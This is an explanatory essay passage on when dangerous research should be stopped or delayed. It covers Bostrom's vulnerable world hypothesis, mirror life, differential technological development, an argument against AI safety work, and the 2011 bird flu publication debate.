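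Bostrom considers four remedies: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing them far more closely and governing the world more effectively. He rejects a general halt to invention as unrealistic and ruinously expensive, though he thinks giving up particular lines of research can make sense.

Changing motives would not help much against easy nukes. Suppose 10,000 people would use such a weapon, and civilisation would collapse once attacks reached some threshold between one and 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Persuading half of the attackers to give up would save civilisation only if the threshold lay between 5,000 and 10,000. The chance is about 7.5%, in line with Bostrom's rough estimate of 5% or 10%.

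Policing could achieve more, at least in theory. In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI examines the recordings, and officers intervene if somebody seems to be preparing an attack. If the system cost about $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1% of world output. Bostrom suggests that governments might have to build it before anyone found a black ball, because a blogger could explain a dangerous discovery to the whole world within days.

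Bostrom acknowledges that such a surveillance system could protect a despot from rebellion or let an intolerant majority control how everyone else lives. A world government could also be a single point of failure, because a bad one might never allow people to try anything else. He says almost nothing about how to weigh these dangers and does not claim that the benefits are greater. The dangers are serious because a perfect surveillance system would itself be a full solution, as useful to a tyrant as to an honest police force.

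False alarms are another problem. Suppose one person in a million is planning an attack, or 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. A system that catches 99% of them and wrongly accuses one innocent person in a thousand would find 7,920 attackers but also accuse about eight million innocent people. It would still miss 80 attackers, which is too many if a single attacker can cause a catastrophe.

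In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance. Both points are reasonable. New technology also improves defences, and Bostrom's main example is a weapon that physics does not allow.

The disagreement is difficult to settle with evidence. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) describes several "persuasion paradoxes" in arguments about superintelligence. If people can describe a route to catastrophe in detail, discovering it doesn't require a superhuman mind. A really convincing warning will probably lead people to prevent the outcome. Most people who could describe a route in detail would sensibly choose not to. The first paradox is specific to AI, but the other two apply equally to black balls. They explain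 why evidence might be missing even if the danger is real, but missing evidence is not a reason to believe in the danger.

Nielsen expects that people will eventually find a recipe for ruin if science continues under today's institutions. But he thinks the danger depends on circumstances as well as the laws of nature. A disease that devastates one population may do nothing to another that is already immune, and long-range missiles are less dangerous if people build an effective missile shield first. The order in which people invent things can therefore affect how dangerous they are. The exceptions are what Nielsen calls "dominant" recipes for ruin, which are extremely hard to defend against whatever else people have invented. Changing the order doesn't help with these, and the only protection may be to stop the research that leads to them.

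### Mirror life

Some biologists think people should stop research that could lead to *mirror life*. Many molecules in living things have a left-handed and a right-handed form, which are mirror images like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror organism would have all of these molecules reversed. No such organism exists, and one could not evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and cannot reverse everything at once.

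A few years ago, many scientists thought it would be exciting to make mirror bacteria. *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, in The Scientist, describes its authors' work towards a mirror cell, which began in about 2018. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) reports that some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia in February 2019 to suggest ideas for the US National Science Foundation to fund, and mirror bacteria became a leading candidate. It also reports that the charitable funder Open Philanthropy began supporting research into the risks that year, after somebody in its biosecurity group suggested looking into them.

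In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had long hoped to create mirror bacteria, argued that nobody should. In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues say that most of them were sceptical of the danger at first. They changed their minds because immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Many of the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check could not attack them either, so they might spread like an invasive species.

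The scientists considered whether a laboratory could make a safe mirror bacterium, such as one that needed a nutrient not found in nature. They concluded that evolution or human error could defeat the safeguard, and that other people could remove it deliberately. People can also remove safeguards from open-weight AI models. Mirror antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some places, but nobody could deploy them across every ecosystem.

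The benefits look small by comparison. Mirror molecules can last longer in the body than ordinary ones and may make good drugs, but chemists can produce them without mirror bacteria. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) finds few foreseeable benefits beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition. In the inequality, b is therefore small and h could be enormous. The value of d is also close to zero, because research on defences does not require mirror bacteria.

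The estimate of h is uncertain. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist who develops synthetic organisms, told Scientific American in *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. But even if he were 95% likely to be right, a 5% chance of worldwide ecological disaster would be a strong reason not to create them for the sake of manufacturing some drugs more easily.

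So far the restraint is mostly voluntary. Think Global Health reports that all known research aimed at creating mirror bacteria has stopped. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, also found no known projects, and puts the technology 10 to 30 years away. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a moratorium and funders have refused to support such work, but that some people were disappointed that no immediate moratorium followed the scientists' meetings. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, proposes a global forum to agree on red lines. A group convened by the Carnegie Endowment is preparing more detailed recommendations, according to its *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* page.

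### Where to stop

Hardly anyone now argues for making a mirror bacterium soon. The dispute is about how far short of that research should stop. A UK Government (2025) note on an expert roundtable warns that banning everything people call "mirror life" could end useful work on drugs and materials, and recommends distinguishing individual molecules from anything that can reproduce. Adamala and colleagues don't want new restrictions on most mirror molecules either, but they want to stop anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They also suggest considering ways to monitor purchases of some materials.

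Scientists disagree about whether to build a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the structure that builds proteins in a cell. WHO says some scientists regard it as a red line. The biochemist Ting Zhu, the most prominent opponent of stopping the wider field, considers a broad moratorium premature in *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (2025). The Spanish biotechnologist Víctor de Lorenzo told Science Media Centre Spain that people should also hear about the possible benefits of mirror life, though he urges caution.

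Restricting only the final step toward a dangerous technology allows more useful research, but leaves less work for anyone who decides to take that step. The UN board warns that mirror life could become cheaper and simpler to make as research continues, so more people could attempt it. Ireland describes a similar worry about two separate fields. Some biologists are learning to make mirror molecules, while others are trying to build ordinary cells from scratch. Neither group is trying to create mirror life, but their combined results might help a terrorist, a hostile state or a curious scientist do so.

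A contributor to *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, in Issues in Science and Technology, makes a related criticism of plans for scientists to "stop and think" at agreed points. Such plans help responsible researchers decide what to do, but somebody who wants to cause a catastrophe will not stop. The agreed points therefore have to come early enough that the remaining work would still be slow, expensive and hard to hide.

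### Protective work first

Even if people are going to solve a dangerous problem eventually, they can try to solve a protective one first. Bostrom calls this *differential technological development*, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them. Sagan and Ostro's advice to survey asteroids before building a deflector is an early example. Another is the effort to replace RSA before anyone has a large quantum computer.

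Solving problems in a different order can help by shortening the time when people have a dangerous tool but no defence against it. Suppose the tool will arrive in 10 years and the defence in 16, with a 2% chance of disaster in each unprotected year. The chance of a disaster before the defence arrives is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%. If funders move money from the tool to the defence, so that the tool arrives after 12 years and the defence after 13, the chance falls to 2%, even though people still invent both.

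Mirror life is a real example. Adamala and colleagues suggest studying how immune systems react to individual mirror molecules and developing ways to detect mirror organisms, without making any such organism or its main precursors. Detection was an open question at the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). In November 2026, Nield's *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* reported that researchers may have found a way to detect mirror organisms. A detector would give earlier warning of an outbreak and hardly help anyone cause one.

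Bostrom also gives laser separation of uranium isotopes as an example of research to avoid. The technique might make nuclear fuel slightly cheaper, but it could let a country enrich uranium for weapons in a smaller plant that uses less energy. He doubts that slightly cheaper electricity would make up for that risk.

These examples are unusually clear. An AI that finds software flaws is much harder to classify, because whether it is protective or dangerous depends on how quickly owners install the fixes. Bostrom admits that the strategy is difficult to carry out, and that it cannot solve a problem where attackers keep the advantage even after both sides have developed everything they can.

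### The doomed climber

Even protective work might do harm if it only half succeeds. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. A kind onlooker should refuse, because the chalk would only let her get higher before falling, and she would die instead of breaking a few bones.

They think AI safety may be like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

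1. AI will certainly have a serious safety failure at some point.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be at its first failure, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if people work on safety than if they don't.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

The argument's conclusion is that people should not work on AI safety. It defines a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The three philosophers present the argument as a puzzle because it seems sound, but most people will find its conclusion hard to believe. They also say it does not apply to every precaution. Locking a front door, for instance, doesn't help anyone develop more powerful methods of burglary.

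The first premise is less secure than it seems, because it depends on how the yearly risk changes. If AI has a 10% chance of failing every year, the chance of a failure within 50 years is over 99%. But if the chance starts at 10% and halves each year, the chance that AI ever fails is only about 19%. Cappelen and colleagues reply that risk can't keep falling this way because every safety measure depends on people and equipment that can fail, and each improvement is harder than the last. They also think that even if AI improved safety as fast as it increased the danger, chance fluctuations would eventually put the danger ahead. These are good reasons to expect some risk to remain. But if the yearly risk stopped falling at one in 10,000, the average wait for a failure would be 10,000 years, and it would be misleading to call failure "certain".

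The second premise is plausible if nothing limits the damage. But a rope or a net can make a climber's fall from any height less serious. Similarly, a well-prepared hospital may cope better with a powerful AI's failure than an unprepared one copes with a weak AI's. Cappelen and colleagues call this reply "mitigation". They accept that some high falls will be cushioned, but the argument still works if higher falls are worse on average.

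The third premise is the most doubtful. It is true of the climber because she can't get higher without chalk, but a company under pressure from competitors may keep building more powerful AI whether or not it is safe. In that case, holding back safety research would not keep AI weak, and somebody could have prevented its first failure. The premise is more plausible for what Nielsen calls market-supplied safety, which makes AI easier to sell.

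The argument is also mainly about the first fall. Refusing the climber chalk saves her life if she breaks an ankle at four feet and never climbs again, but it only postpones the worse fall if she is back the next month. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a family of replies they call "holism", which take into account more than the first failure, including what people learn from it and the good that AI does in the meantime. Once later failures are included, the argument also depends on the assumption that a small disaster would make people stop or take much more care. Some disasters have done that, but nobody knows whether an AI disaster would.

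Even if the argument fails as a case against all safety work, it is still useful to ask whether each safety measure helps developers go further with a technology or limits the harm if they fail. A measure that helps them go further can still be worth having, but only if they have a good chance of succeeding.

### The bird flu papers

The choice between stopping, delaying and censoring research became practical in 2011. Two teams of virologists, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. Fouchier's team sent its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*.

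In December the US government's biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but the pause lasted about a year. A World Health Organization meeting in February favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. At the end of March the advisory board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to six for Fouchier's. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June.

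Supporters of publication argued that the results would help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Bostrom mentions the flu debate as an example of a more general argument that openness lets more people work on countermeasures. Critics doubted that officials could test wild viruses quickly enough to benefit, and feared an accident or a deliberate release.

Censorship was difficult in practice because some health officials and vaccine researchers had a good reason to see the missing details, but no organisation had a system for deciding who qualified or for keeping the details from everybody else. It was also late to start keeping the work secret, since Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011 and reviewers had already read the papers.

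The delay of about half a year gave the teams time to explain their results better, including that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air, and it gave governments time to think about oversight. It was too short to develop and distribute a new vaccine. Nobody is known to have misused the papers since, but this is weak evidence that publishing them was safe, because the harm people feared was rare and extreme.

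By the time a paper reaches a journal, the virus exists and several people know how to make it. It is better to intervene when deciding whether to fund the experiment. In 2014 the US government paused funding for some experiments that could make flu and certain other viruses more dangerous, and in 2017 it replaced the pause with a system for reviewing such proposals before funding them.

### If somebody else will solve it anyway

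Keeping a discovery secret also becomes harder as more people make it. Suppose 20 laboratories each find the same dangerous result, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, even though each laboratory is careful and means well. Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*. The laboratories could reduce the problem by agreeing to follow a joint decision.

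The same reasoning weakens the case for leaving a problem unsolved. GCHQ kept public-key cryptography secret, but other people published it within a few years. Restraint is more promising for mirror life, because creating it would require large investments and major technical advances, and nobody is known to be attempting it. Restraint is much less promising for AI hacking ability, which several companies in competing countries are developing and can sell.

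Holding back research can also lead to deaths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a line of research would produce a drug that saves 10,000 people a year, but would also reveal how to start a pandemic. There is a 1% chance that somebody would then start one and kill 20 million people, an expected loss of 200,000 lives. If the researchers hold back, a rival makes the same discovery five years later, and 50,000 people whom the drug would have saved die in the meantime. If other scientists use those five years to develop defences that halve the death toll of a pandemic, the delay also prevents an expected 100,000 deaths and is worthwhile. If nobody works on defences, the delay only postpones the pandemic risk, and the 50,000 people still die.
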